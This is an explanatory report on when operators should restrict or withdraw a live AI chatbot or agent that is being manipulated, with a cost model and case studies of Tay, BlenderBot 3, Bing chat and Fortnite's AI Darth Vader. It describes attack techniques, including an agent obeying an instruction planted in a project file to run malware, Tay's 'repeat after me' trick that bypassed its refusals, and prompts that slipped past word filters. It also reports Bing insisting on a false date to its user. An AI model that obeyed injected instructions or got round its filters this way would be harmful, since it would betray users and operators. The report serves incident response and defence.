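# When to intervene in a live AI system that is being manipulated

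## The decision an operator faces

Companies offer the public AI chatbots that answer questions on a website, AI accounts that reply to posts on a social network, and AI agents that can also take actions such as sending email or running code. The company that runs such a system is its operator, and it can change, restrict or stop the system while people are using it. Some users, and some outsiders who never open the chat window, manipulate the system, which means they deliberately try to make it behave in ways the operator does not intend. Manipulation can lead the system to insult people, leak private data, give instructions for a weapon, or take an unauthorised action on someone's computer.

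When a harmful output appears, the operator rarely knows at first whether it comes from manipulation or is one of the odd failures that all AI systems produce. Intervening at once may cut off a service that thousands of people are using properly, but waiting for a clear pattern may let the harm spread. Computer security has an older version of this dilemma and a good deal of written guidance on it. The dilemma is somewhat different for AI systems, mainly because they work fast and the same input does not always give the same output.

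### How people manipulate a live system

The simplest form of manipulation is persuasion by one user. For example, a customer might argue with a shop's AI assistant for forty messages until it agrees to a refund that the shop's policy rules out. A coordinated crowd can apply the same pressure from many accounts, as when members of a forum agree to send a chatbot slurs until it repeats them. Something similar happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

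A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards, such as asking for forbidden instructions written as a scene in a play. A jailbreak is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Blocking the first bad output does little to contain a universal jailbreak once the technique is circulating.

In its narrow sense, prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to find popular projects and set one up. An attacker has written an instruction in a project's description file telling the AI to download and run a malicious program, and the assistant obeys. Security writers often use the term more widely. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), for example,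 also counts a user's own crafted message as prompt injection and calls the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful to an operator because when the instructions are hidden, the person in the conversation is often the victim. Suspending a victim's account punishes the wrong person and leaves the malicious file in place for other assistants to read.

### The measures available

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding when a released model proves dangerous, sorts the operator's options into limits on who can use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and full shutdown. It gives no speeds for these measures, so the ones below are estimates based on how each measure works. They assume that the operator built the controls beforehand and that someone with authority to use them is awake.

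| Measure, mildest first | Who loses service | How fast the operator can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a reply | One user, for one message | Under a second if a classifier (a smaller automated system that labels outputs as acceptable or harmful) already covers the harm; minutes for a crude word filter |
| Limit conversation length | Everyone who holds long conversations, most of them innocent | Minutes, as a change of settings |
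| Suspend an account | The account holder, and the customers of any business that runs on that account | Seconds if automatic, hours if a person reviews the case |
| Disable a feature | Everyone who uses that feature, such as web browsing | Minutes |
| Hand over to a human | Nobody entirely, though people wait | Seconds to minutes for one conversation with staff on shift; days for a large deployment |
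| Roll back to an earlier version | All users lose what the newer version added | Minutes to hours if the older version is ready to run |
| Withdraw the system | Everyone, including businesses that built products on it | Minutes to carry out; the decision usually takes longer |

The order is only approximate, and a severe measure can still fail to stop the manipulation. O'Brien and colleagues include session resets and a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) as ways to reduce what a model carries over from earlier messages. These measures undo persuasion built up over forty messages but do nothing against a jailbreak that works in a single message.

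For prompt injection, the better target is the source of the instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to quarantine the data source of a system that looks things up in documents, reset the memory of one that keeps notes between conversations, and disable an agent's tools. Rolling back to an older model can fail because that model may well repeat the behaviour if it reads the same corrupted memory. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that some incidents require the operator to erase or quarantine stored memories.

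Operators can also limit which users a measure affects. For a suspected data leak, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests disabling the affected connector and restricting the AI feature to a smaller group until staff understand the problem. O'Brien and colleagues propose a more severe version, in which the operator cuts off everyone except vetted, safety-critical customers. In a scenario they invented, however, a company rejects this exception because the attackers' hacking tools are good enough to take over the vetted accounts.

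Withdrawing a system harms more people than any other measure. In some industries, they warn, it could cause deaths or serious economic damage, so they want operators and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suspect that withdrawal will become harder to choose. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them.

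### Four moments, and the delays between them

An incident has four key moments: the first harmful output, detection, the decision, and containment, when further harm stops even if nobody yet understands the cause. Harm can build up throughout. By the time an operator spends an hour deciding what to do, the problem may already have gone unnoticed for a day.

Operators detect manipulation late because it looks like ordinary use. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attacker who talks a customer chatbot into revealing another user's data, which looks like a normal successful request in network monitoring. Microsoft writes on its security blog that many organisations do not yet monitor their AI systems for signals such as a spike in user reports or a shift in a classifier's confidence, and may first hear of an incident from social media or customer complaints. By then a gap in a safety classifier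 may have let through thousands of harmful outputs.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), a manual for security staff who know little about generative AI, lists some earlier warning signs, including repeated queries with small variations and a rapid rise in unusual requests from particular sources. Both also occur in honest use. A confused customer rephrases the same question five times, and a school class can produce a burst of strange requests from one address. If an operator sets its alarms to catch every such case, its staff will soon ignore them.

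Once staff detect manipulation, they have to work out what the user saw, what the system had read and which version of the model was running before they decide whether to intervene. Microsoft notes that the privacy defaults of AI systems (minimal logging, short retention) leave less of this information on record. Repeating the prompt may not help, since the model may answer differently the second time. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* covers a June 2026 manual in which Microsoft tries to give investigators a consistent way to reconstruct activity in its own AI products, which suggests that many investigators did not have one.

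The other cause of delay at this stage is unclear authority. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out and lawyers advise. If nobody has settled this beforehand, staff spend the first hour on phone calls. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord, as a model for spreading the power to intervene. Rehearsal seems to be rare even in ordinary computer security. A Microsoft research director told CyberScoop that only one organisation in four has a response plan and has practised it.

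After an operator decides to intervene, containment still depends on engineering work. The feature may have no off switch, or customers who rely on it may need a fallback in place first. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a target for this step: within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, the operator should be able to carry out at least one containment action without knowing the root cause. The 60 minutes start at the declaration, so an operator could meet the target even after missing the manipulation for a week.

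Software can take some of these steps without waiting for a person. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds a response system into an AI agent's working loop. The system checks the agent's recent actions and surroundings for signs of an incident, directs the agent to contain and repair the damage with its own tools, and then writes a rule to block similar incidents later. *AIR* reports success rates above 90% for detection, repair and the blocking rules across three types of agent. An operator would also want to know how often such a system interrupts legitimate work, which a detection rate does not measure.

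### Stepping in at once, or watching first

An operator can't take back a harmful output once a user has it. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a model explains how to design a new pathogen. The damage may be done once the text reaches the user, so a filter has to stop it automatically. Less extreme outputs also spread, because screenshots of a post remain after it is deleted. OWASP therefore asks organisations to rate AI risks by velocity, or how quickly harm follows a trigger, as well as by likelihood and impact.

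An operator can usually contain the harm before diagnosing its cause. Microsoft calls this "Containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel. This seems to suit AI systems especially well, because the harmful behaviour may come from a mixture of training data, retrieved documents and the user's own messages. Investigators may never isolate a single defect, so an operator that waits for a full explanation could wait indefinitely. NIST, the US standards institute, warned in its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker goes on to harm others.

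Microsoft also argues that needless escalation does little harm, while late escalation can do a great deal. This is a convincing argument for raising an alarm inside the company, but not for withdrawing a product, because a mistaken withdrawal affects everyone who was using it.

Those users are one reason to watch before intervening. A single output may also be noise, or the operator's own security testers may have set off the alarm. Resetting a memory or purging a conversation can destroy the only record of the attack, and running the prompt again may not reproduce it. Intervening also alerts the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues mention that defenders sometimes hold back to avoid this while they learn who the intruder is and how to keep them out.

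The current American guidance, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), tells responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate further. Some organisations divert an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated copy where they can watch without exposing real systems. NIST cautions that even this can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access in the meantime. The 2012 guide it replaced told organisations not to watch attackers any other way. A public chatbot has no such sandbox by default, so real people may be reading its replies while the operator watches.

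For a chatbot, the loss of evidence looks like the weakest of these reasons to wait. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, but where logs exist, copying them along with the system's instructions and settings need not take long. Harm to innocent users is a stronger reason, but it applies mostly to the severe measures and much less to blocking a reply.

### A simple cost comparison

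A small calculation, offered only as an illustration, makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that manipulation is under way, r the number of harmful outputs per hour if it is, d the hours of waiting needed to find out, L the harm of each output, and C the cost of an intervention that turns out to be unneeded. Intervene now if

p·r·d·L > (1 − p)·C

An operator should intervene when the expected harm from waiting exceeds the expected harm from intervening needlessly. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the system is being manipulated, that manipulation would produce 50 harmful outputs an hour, and that finding out would take two hours. If each harmful output does damage L and a needless intervention does damage C, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 × 2 × L, or 20L, from waiting and 0.8C from intervening. The operator should therefore intervene if C is below 25L, which means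 a needless intervention would do less damage than 25 harmful outputs.

Turned round, the rule gives the probability above which a measure is worth taking, which is C / (C + r·d·L). With the same r and d, and with invented costs for four measures:

| Measure | Cost if unneeded | Intervene if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Block suspicious replies | 5L | about 5% |
| Suspend the accounts involved | 25L | 20% |
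| Disable a feature | 100L | 50% |
| Withdraw the system | 1,000L | about 91% |

An operator that can only withdraw the system has to be nearly certain that the system is being manipulated before it acts. If the operator can filter the system's replies, it can act when the chance of manipulation is only one in twenty.

Milder measures usually stop less of the harm, so the calculation should count only the harm they prevent. If a filter catches 80% of the harmful outputs, the operator should switch it on when C is below 20L instead of 25L. The filter also changes the next decision. Only 10 harmful outputs an hour now get through, so at the same p, withdrawal makes sense only if its own C is below 5L. An early measure with a low C therefore gives the operator more time to watch the system before deciding whether to withdraw it.

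If the outputs double in the second hour, waiting lets through 150 of them and the limit on C rises from 25L to 37.5L. If good logs cut the investigation to 15 minutes, the limit falls to about 3L and watching is often the better choice. If an output could help someone build a weapon, L is so large that almost any suspicion justifies acting. The rule leaves out whatever the operator might learn by watching the attacker, and it treats the hundredth copy of an insult as equally harmful to the first. In practice, p is probably the hardest number to supply, because it depends on how reliable the alarms are, especially how often they go off when nothing is wrong.

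## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and two messaging services. The company took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted people by name. Many users had set out to make it do this. Enough is known about the timing to estimate how long Tay kept running after Microsoft could have recognised the manipulation.

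### Why Microsoft was confident

Microsoft built Tay on the same technology as XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had run in China since 2014. When Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce had 15 million users on one Chinese social network. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users saw Tay, reported that XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Microsoft's bots in China and Japan had not caused it similar trouble.

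XiaoIce's record was weak evidence about how Tay would fare on Twitter, because users who come to a bot for comfort don't usually probe its defences. People often turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or a lost job, and often told it "I love you", according to a newspaper report quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

Microsoft tested Tay before release. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) quotes a blog post in which the company described extensive filtering, user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testers with that aim would look for dull or confusing replies and have less reason to check what a hostile crowd could make the bot post.

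### The sixteen hours

Published times for Tay's launch and shutdown differ, but each is correct in some local time. *Tay AI*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, puts the first tweet at 8:14 am, while TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) puts it at 1:14 pm. TechCabal is a Nigerian outlet, and Nigeria was five hours ahead of the American east coast that week. Public Radio Tulsa (2016) dates the shutdown to Thursday, and Wired dates it to Wednesday evening.

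Tay posted its first tweet at 12:14 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on Wednesday and its farewell at 04:20 UTC on Thursday, 16 hours and 6 minutes later. These times are decoded from the tweets' web addresses, as listed by Know Your Meme. Each address contains a long number that Twitter generated from the time of posting. At Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, on Pacific time, the whole episode fell within Wednesday.

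The best account of the attack comes from Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who read the threads about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users enjoy provoking people. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), he gives times without a time zone. They are almost certainly Pacific, because he puts the first thread at 11:00 am and Know Your Meme puts it at 2 pm Eastern.

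| UTC | Redmond | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:14 | 5:14 am | Tay posts its first tweet |
| about 18:00 | 11:00 am | The first thread about Tay appears on /pol/ |
| about 23:50 | 4:50 pm | A user finds that Tay will post any text given to it after the words "repeat after me" |
| 23:55 | 4:55 pm | Instructions for the trick appear on /pol/, with an example |
| 00:59 | 5:59 pm | Tay tweets that it hates everybody |
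| 01:31 | 6:31 pm | Zoë Quinn, a game developer, complains publicly of an insult from Tay |
| 03:45 | 8:45 pm | Tay tweets that Hitler was right |
| 04:20 | 9:20 pm | Tay posts its farewell and goes offline |

The times of the two hateful tweets are inferred. Rivas and colleagues print four tweets with times from 8:32 pm on 23 March to 11:45 am the next day. These times fall within the 16 hours Tay was online only if they are in a time zone eight hours ahead of UTC. They write that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but by the times they print, the change took about twelve and a half hours.

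Nobody seems to have recorded the first offensive post. Users of /pol/ began sharing screenshots almost as soon as the first thread opened, and the thread drew 315 replies. Many of the screenshots were about Hitler or Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video games industry. Thomas describes these early attempts as random trolling by people who had no idea how Tay worked, and thinks they did little damage. The trick discovered at 4:50 pm gave them a reliable method. People on 8chan, a similar forum, also took part, and other Twitter users joined in when they saw it working.

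It is less clear whether staff intervened while Tay was still running. Know Your Meme, citing another website, reports that Microsoft deleted racist tweets and altered the bot throughout the day. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) also describes hours of deletions, but the only deletion it dates was on Thursday morning, after the shutdown.

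Tay's replies about Gamergate gave the newspaper a better clue that staff had stepped in. Tay had told one supporter of the campaign "i think i do", and then began sending other users nearly identical messages condemning it. Thomas, however, attributed these messages to a rule that programmers had written to deter trolls. He does not say when they wrote it, so it may predate the launch.

Microsoft probably intervened while Tay was running, but deleting tweets one at a time could not have contained the abuse, because Tay sent roughly 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute.

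### Dictated posts and composed posts

In the most common method, a user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed, and the user supplied text that Tay then posted. The user could then share a screenshot of only Tay's post, which made the words look like Tay's own. Davi Ottenheimer's *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) describes the method and compares it to talking into a tape recorder and then accusing the machine.

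In an exchange reported by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark, and Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then asked Tay to repeat the remark, and it did. The trick was so effective because Tay evidently had some protection against composing such a statement, but the repeat function bypassed it.

Users also exploited a picture game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. It captioned a picture of a Nazi leader "swag alert". A word filter would have passed that caption, because only the picture made it offensive.

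Tay produced some offensive replies without being told what to say. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "it was made up".

Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was almost always the cause. However, he published only a small sample, which he acknowledges was not random. Thomas found at least one offensive reply, the one about Gervais, that did not follow the trigger phrase. Dictation probably produced most of the worst posts, but nobody has published a count showing what share.

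### What Tay learned from its users

Trolls may not have taught Tay to compose its offensive replies, although Microsoft encouraged the idea that they had by advertising that Tay became smarter the more people talked to it. Some of the learning is documented. Tay recorded conversations so that it could adapt its language to each person, and an article in the AI Incident Database lists the details in Tay's "simple profile" of a user, such as nickname, favourite food and relationship status. Microsoft kept anonymised conversations for up to a year. Before release, it had also trained Tay on "public data" and on material written by comedians.

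None of this shows that abuse from one user changed what Tay said to another within those 16 hours. Know Your Meme asserts that it did, and Rivas and colleagues write that Tay absorbed the phrases it repeated. Thomas first made the same claim, but withdrew it after searching later conversations for dictated text and finding none. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, also rejected the idea that Tay had learned to be racist. He told the Los Angeles Times that Tay had most likely reflected what people said to it (*Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*).

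Another possibility is that Tay could produce offensive text before anyone spoke to it. Smerity's *TayAndYou* traces one of its witty replies to an almost identical message from a month earlier. He argues that many of the worst tweets also came from the training data, and that Tay may not have learned from live conversations at all. His example is weaker evidence for the second claim, since a bot can reuse old text and still learn from new users.

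The origin of the repeat function is uncertain too. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas reports finding a "repeat after me" rule in the code of ALICE, a free chatbot much older than Tay, and infers that Microsoft had reused this code or something like it. But the public version of ALICE that he tried answered the phrase with three dots, and copied text only when he typed "repeat this". His theory is plausible but far from proven.

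Other chatbots do seem to have learned abuse from users. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot turned racist within a day or two. The logs suggested that one hostile person was responsible. The developer left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Months later it was much less racist but still lapsed occasionally.

The cause matters because each explanation calls for a different repair. If users dictated the abuse, Microsoft could have disabled one function. If Tay had learned it, Microsoft would have had to erase what Tay had stored, and if the training data was poisoned, it would have needed a new model or better filters. Withdrawing Tay contained the problem without Microsoft having to know the cause.

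### Microsoft's explanation and the accidental return

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. The company first told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how people were treating it. In a later statement, printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised, described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability he did not specify, and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for it.

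The threads on /pol/ support the charge that the attack was coordinated, at least in the loose sense that people shared a method and encouraged each other to use it. Thomas objects that Microsoft's real mistake was failing to find and remove the repeat function before launch, since ordinary software checks should have caught it. Both explanations can be true. A tester who tried to make Tay say something vile would probably have found the function quickly.

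Lee promised that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Tay was back online. Microsoft said it had reactivated the account by mistake, and Rivas and colleagues write that the developers were testing the bot at the time. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* that Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. The bot then got stuck telling users, several times a second, that they were too fast and should take a rest.

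Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before Microsoft took it offline again. That is 280 a minute, nearly three times its average rate on the first day, so an alarm on posting speed alone could have caught the problem. A user posted a tweet showing the loop at 07:34 UTC on 30 March, according to the timestamp encoded in the tweet's URL. It was just after half past midnight in Redmond. Tay was still offline in 2020, according to Rivas and colleagues.

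### When the pattern became visible

An operator watching Tay on the first day would have had several chances to recognise the manipulation. The estimates below assume that Tay tweeted at an even pace.

| Signal | Time left before shutdown | Tweets still to come |
|---|---|---|
| First thread on /pol/ | 10 hours 20 minutes | about 62,000 |
| Instructions for the repeat trick | 4 hours 25 minutes | about 26,000 |
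| Quinn's public complaint | 2 hours 49 minutes | about 17,000 |

The thread at 11:00 am showed that people were trying to manipulate Tay, but not that they had found a reliable way to do it. The thread justified closer monitoring and perhaps stricter filters.

The record first clearly shows a pattern, rather than a single bad reply, with the instructions at 4:55 pm. From then on, the same three words preceded offensive posts from different accounts, and a search of Tay's incoming messages would have found them. Anyone who saw one such exchange could also have typed the phrase and confirmed in a minute that Tay would repeat whatever came next. If Microsoft had taken half an hour to notice and check, about 23,000 of Tay's tweets would still have been unsent.

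Withdrawing Tay at that point would have disrupted users very little, because it was an entertainment experiment less than a day old and no business relied on it. Disabling only the repeat function, if engineers could do so separately, would have been even less disruptive and might have given them time to examine the replies Tay generated rather than repeated. Microsoft took a similarly mild step with Bing chat in 2023, when it added limits and kept the service online.

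Many of the estimated 26,000 tweets were ordinary chat, and nobody has published the proportion that were abusive. The true number of tweets after 4:55 pm may be higher, because Tay's audience was growing and the evening was probably busier than the early morning. But Neff and Nagy put the total at just over 93,000 instead of 96,000, which lowers the estimate slightly. None of these totals includes Tay's conversations on the two messaging services.

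The starting point is also uncertain. Thomas's times come mainly from one forum, and someone elsewhere may have discovered the trick earlier. A screenshot of the Holocaust reply shows 10:25 pm with no time zone. It cannot be Pacific time, because Tay was already offline by then. Tay posted the reply two and a half hours after the instructions appeared if the time is Eastern, but an hour and a half before they appeared if it is London time. The London time would mean an operator had an earlier warning, though still only a single bad reply.

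The largest gap in the public record is when Microsoft noticed the abuse. The company said only that it became aware of it within the first 24 hours, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 4 hours and 25 minutes went to noticing the problem and how much to deciding what to do. Shutting Tay down probably took little of that time. When Tay came back online by mistake a week later, Microsoft took it offline again within about 15 minutes.

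## Chatbots kept online while limits were added

Three later chatbots offended people, as Tay had, but stayed online. Meta left BlenderBot 3 running in August 2022 after it repeated antisemitic stereotypes, and announced no new measures. In February 2023, Microsoft took about five days to shorten conversations with its Bing chatbot. Epic Games patched a talking Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite in May 2025 while people kept playing, and says its first fix took half an hour.

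### BlenderBot 3, August 2022

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a research chatbot that could search the internet and keep a long-term memory, and that Meta planned to improve with data from its users. Meta opened it to adults in the United States on Friday 5 August 2022. According to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users first had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose.

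People began sharing odd replies the same day. Information Age (2022) reproduces a tweet of 5 August about the bot's opinions of Meta's chief executive, and reports that the bot claimed Donald Trump was still president. Fortune (2022) reports on a screenshot from the journalist Jeff Horwitz that appeared to show the bot saying that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Horwitz posted it on the Sunday, judging by the number in the tweet's address. It is unclear how many of these replies people deliberately provoked.

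Meta responded on Monday 8 August, three days after the first complaints. Joelle Pineau, who ran its fundamental AI research, called the replies "painful" to see but argued that researchers need public demonstrations to build robust chatbots. She said users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. Meta AI based these figures on feedback from a quarter of participants, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages. If the percentages are shares of those 260,000 messages, users flagged about 290 as inappropriate. The original announcement had said that users flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate.

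These figures probably understate how often the bot was offensive. Three-quarters of participants gave no feedback, and users who had coaxed an insult out of the bot had little reason to report it. The figures also give a mildly rude reply the same weight as an antisemitic one.

Pineau announced no new limit, but Meta had built several safeguards before launch. BlenderBot 3 chose its words with two mechanisms that had to agree. One predicted fluent text, and the other was a classifier trained on examples of good and bad replies. When the bot detected a sensitive topic, it tried to change the subject. The page also showed users when the system had caught an inappropriate reply.

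Meta had also taken precautions against users teaching the bot to be abusive. It collected feedback, retrained the model and put the new version online, so a hostile crowd could not immediately change what the model said to everyone else. During retraining, it discarded suspicious feedback or gave it less weight, and judged whether to trust users by their behaviour across many conversations.

Closing the web page would have ended the public conversations but not recalled the model. Meta had already published the code and smaller versions, and offered the full-sized one to approved researchers.

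### Bing chat, February 2023

Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI. The company admitted people gradually from a waiting list. In one early dispute, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and would be released on 16 December 2022, then confirmed that the current date was 12 February 2023. Willison (2023), a programmer's blog, presents the exchange as the chatbot gaslighting its user.

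On the evening of Wednesday 15 February, Microsoft published a review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. Microsoft had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. The review came out before New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's column about his own conversation with Bing. GeekWire reported on Thursday morning that Roose had found the conversation so unsettling that he could not sleep.

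On 17 February, a date given in TechHQ's *ChatGPT*, Microsoft limited all users to 5 turns per session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. The limit came five days after the *Avatar* exchange and two days after Microsoft's diagnosis. The problem may have begun earlier, since other users may have encountered it before 12 February.

### How a cap on length works

A language model does not store the conversation, so the service resends earlier messages with each new question. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product's safeguards, lists what the model received each time: the new message, the recent conversation, relevant search results and the metaprompt, Microsoft's standing instructions on how to behave. As a conversation grows, the metaprompt makes up a smaller share of the model's input.

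Microsoft thought that the model could then lose track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the person provoking it. Copying is likely to reinforce itself, because the model rereads its earlier hostile replies before writing the next one.

Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, so the model never had more than four earlier exchanges to read. Microsoft cleared the conversation after the fifth turn, and a user who wanted to provoke Bing had to start over. The daily limit allowed ten full sessions. Because of the cap, Microsoft did not have to identify which long conversations were turning hostile, a much harder task for which other operators have built detectors.

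The cap could not prevent failures early in a conversation. Bing was wrong about *Avatar* by its second reply, for example, although a cap would have cut short any argument that followed. Microsoft seems to have known that length was not the only problem. Willison writes that the company also added aggressive filters, which ended a conversation when someone encouraged Bing to talk about its opinions or feelings.

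### What the cap cost ordinary users

Someone planning a family holiday might spend five turns giving Bing the dates, the budget and the children's ages, and Bing would no longer have any of that information when answering the sixth question. The filters also blocked harmless questions. Purewal, in *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, found that Bing declined to answer "How are you?" and even "What is Bing Chat?"

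Microsoft defended the cap in its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, by pointing out that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is not very informative. At two messages per turn, 50 messages is 25 turns, so the 1% excludes conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the cap also interrupted. Microsoft did not publish how many of those there were.

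Users asked Microsoft to bring back longer conversations, and it began loosening the cap within a week. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) and *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* cover the changes up to 8 March. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) cover the later changes.

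| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Between 8 March and 1 June | 15 | 150 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft raised the limit in small steps, which let it see whether the hostile replies came back. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, wrote on 7 March that the latest limit seemed to be "holding up fine" and that he hoped to raise it again. Meanwhile, Microsoft added a counter under each reply showing people how many turns they had left.

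By 1 June the limit was twice the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. Microsoft had presumably fixed part of the underlying problem, although it did not explain how. The limit let it work on the problem for three and a half months without taking the chatbot offline.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite, May 2025

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games gave Fortnite a Darth Vader character that could hold spoken conversations with players. The character used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to generate its replies and a synthetic copy of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice to speak them.

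Players got it to swear within an hour and a half. A streamer called Loserfruit used two swear words in a question about what food Vader was eating. Vader repeated both and added, "Such vulgarity does not become you." This resembles the dictation that worked on Tay, except that Loserfruit did not have to ask Vader to repeat the words. Epic had foreseen this failure and had instructed the character never to "say or repeat any offensive word", according to a leak reported in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025).

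PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* gives most of the times:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 am | The update goes live |
| By 8:30 am | A clip of Vader swearing is circulating |
| About 9:10 am | Another player shows Vader using a homophobic slur |
| 11:19 am | Epic announces that it has fixed the swearing |

Epic told the games site Kotaku that it had issued a hotfix, a small correction to a live product, "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". Outsiders can't confirm the figure, because Epic did not say when Vader first swore or when the fix took effect. Epic announced the fix publicly nearly three hours after the clip began circulating, but the fix may already have been working by then.

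If the 30-minute figure is right, the fix was in place by 9:00 am. The clip of the slur appeared about ten minutes later, so the fix probably did not cover it. The player had led Vader to the slur by talking about "carcinogens" and apparently asking about British slang for cigarettes. Epic then made a separate correction for that prompt, as Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports.

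Taylor-Hill's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* describes players finding new workarounds even as Epic closed old ones. According to PC Gamer, one was a joke name that looks innocent in writing but sounds obscene when spoken. A filter that checks only the written reply would probably miss it.

Epic had also built in a penalty for players who kept trying to make Vader break the rules. Vader would leave the player's squad, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. The penalty did not affect other players and could discourage long attempts, but it did little about a player who succeeded on the first try and posted the clip.

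### What made a partial measure possible

| | BlenderBot 3 | Bing chat | Darth Vader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public report found | 5 August 2022 | 12 February 2023 | 16 May 2025, by 8:30 am |
| First new measure | None announced | 17 February | Fix announced at 11:19 am |
| Interval | Three days to a public reply | Five days | 30 minutes by Epic's account; nearly three hours to the announcement |
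| Known trigger | None | Long conversations | Swearing at the character, then particular prompts |
| Controls the operator already had | Classifiers and filters | Signed-in accounts and a way to clear a conversation | Instructions, filters and adjustable safety settings |

Of the three companies, Microsoft benefited most from knowing the trigger, which was conversation length. Length is easy to count, and a limit on it works whatever the user says, so one rule covered a great many hostile conversations. Epic's triggers were individual prompts. It could quickly correct the reply to one, but then had to do the same for the next one that players found. Meta had no obvious trigger to remove, since the offensive replies ranged from politics to religion. Its realistic choices were probably to tighten the filters on every conversation, close the demonstration or leave it as it was.

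The companies could act quickly only because they had some of the controls ready. Microsoft required people to sign in, which let it count each person's turns over a day. Once the cap existed, Microsoft could change it easily, and on 6 March 2023 the session limit dropped from eight to six by mistake. Epic had written instructions and filters for Vader before launch, and Game File notes that Google's model came with adjustable safety settings. Epic did not say which of these it changed, but any of them would be quicker to change than the model itself.

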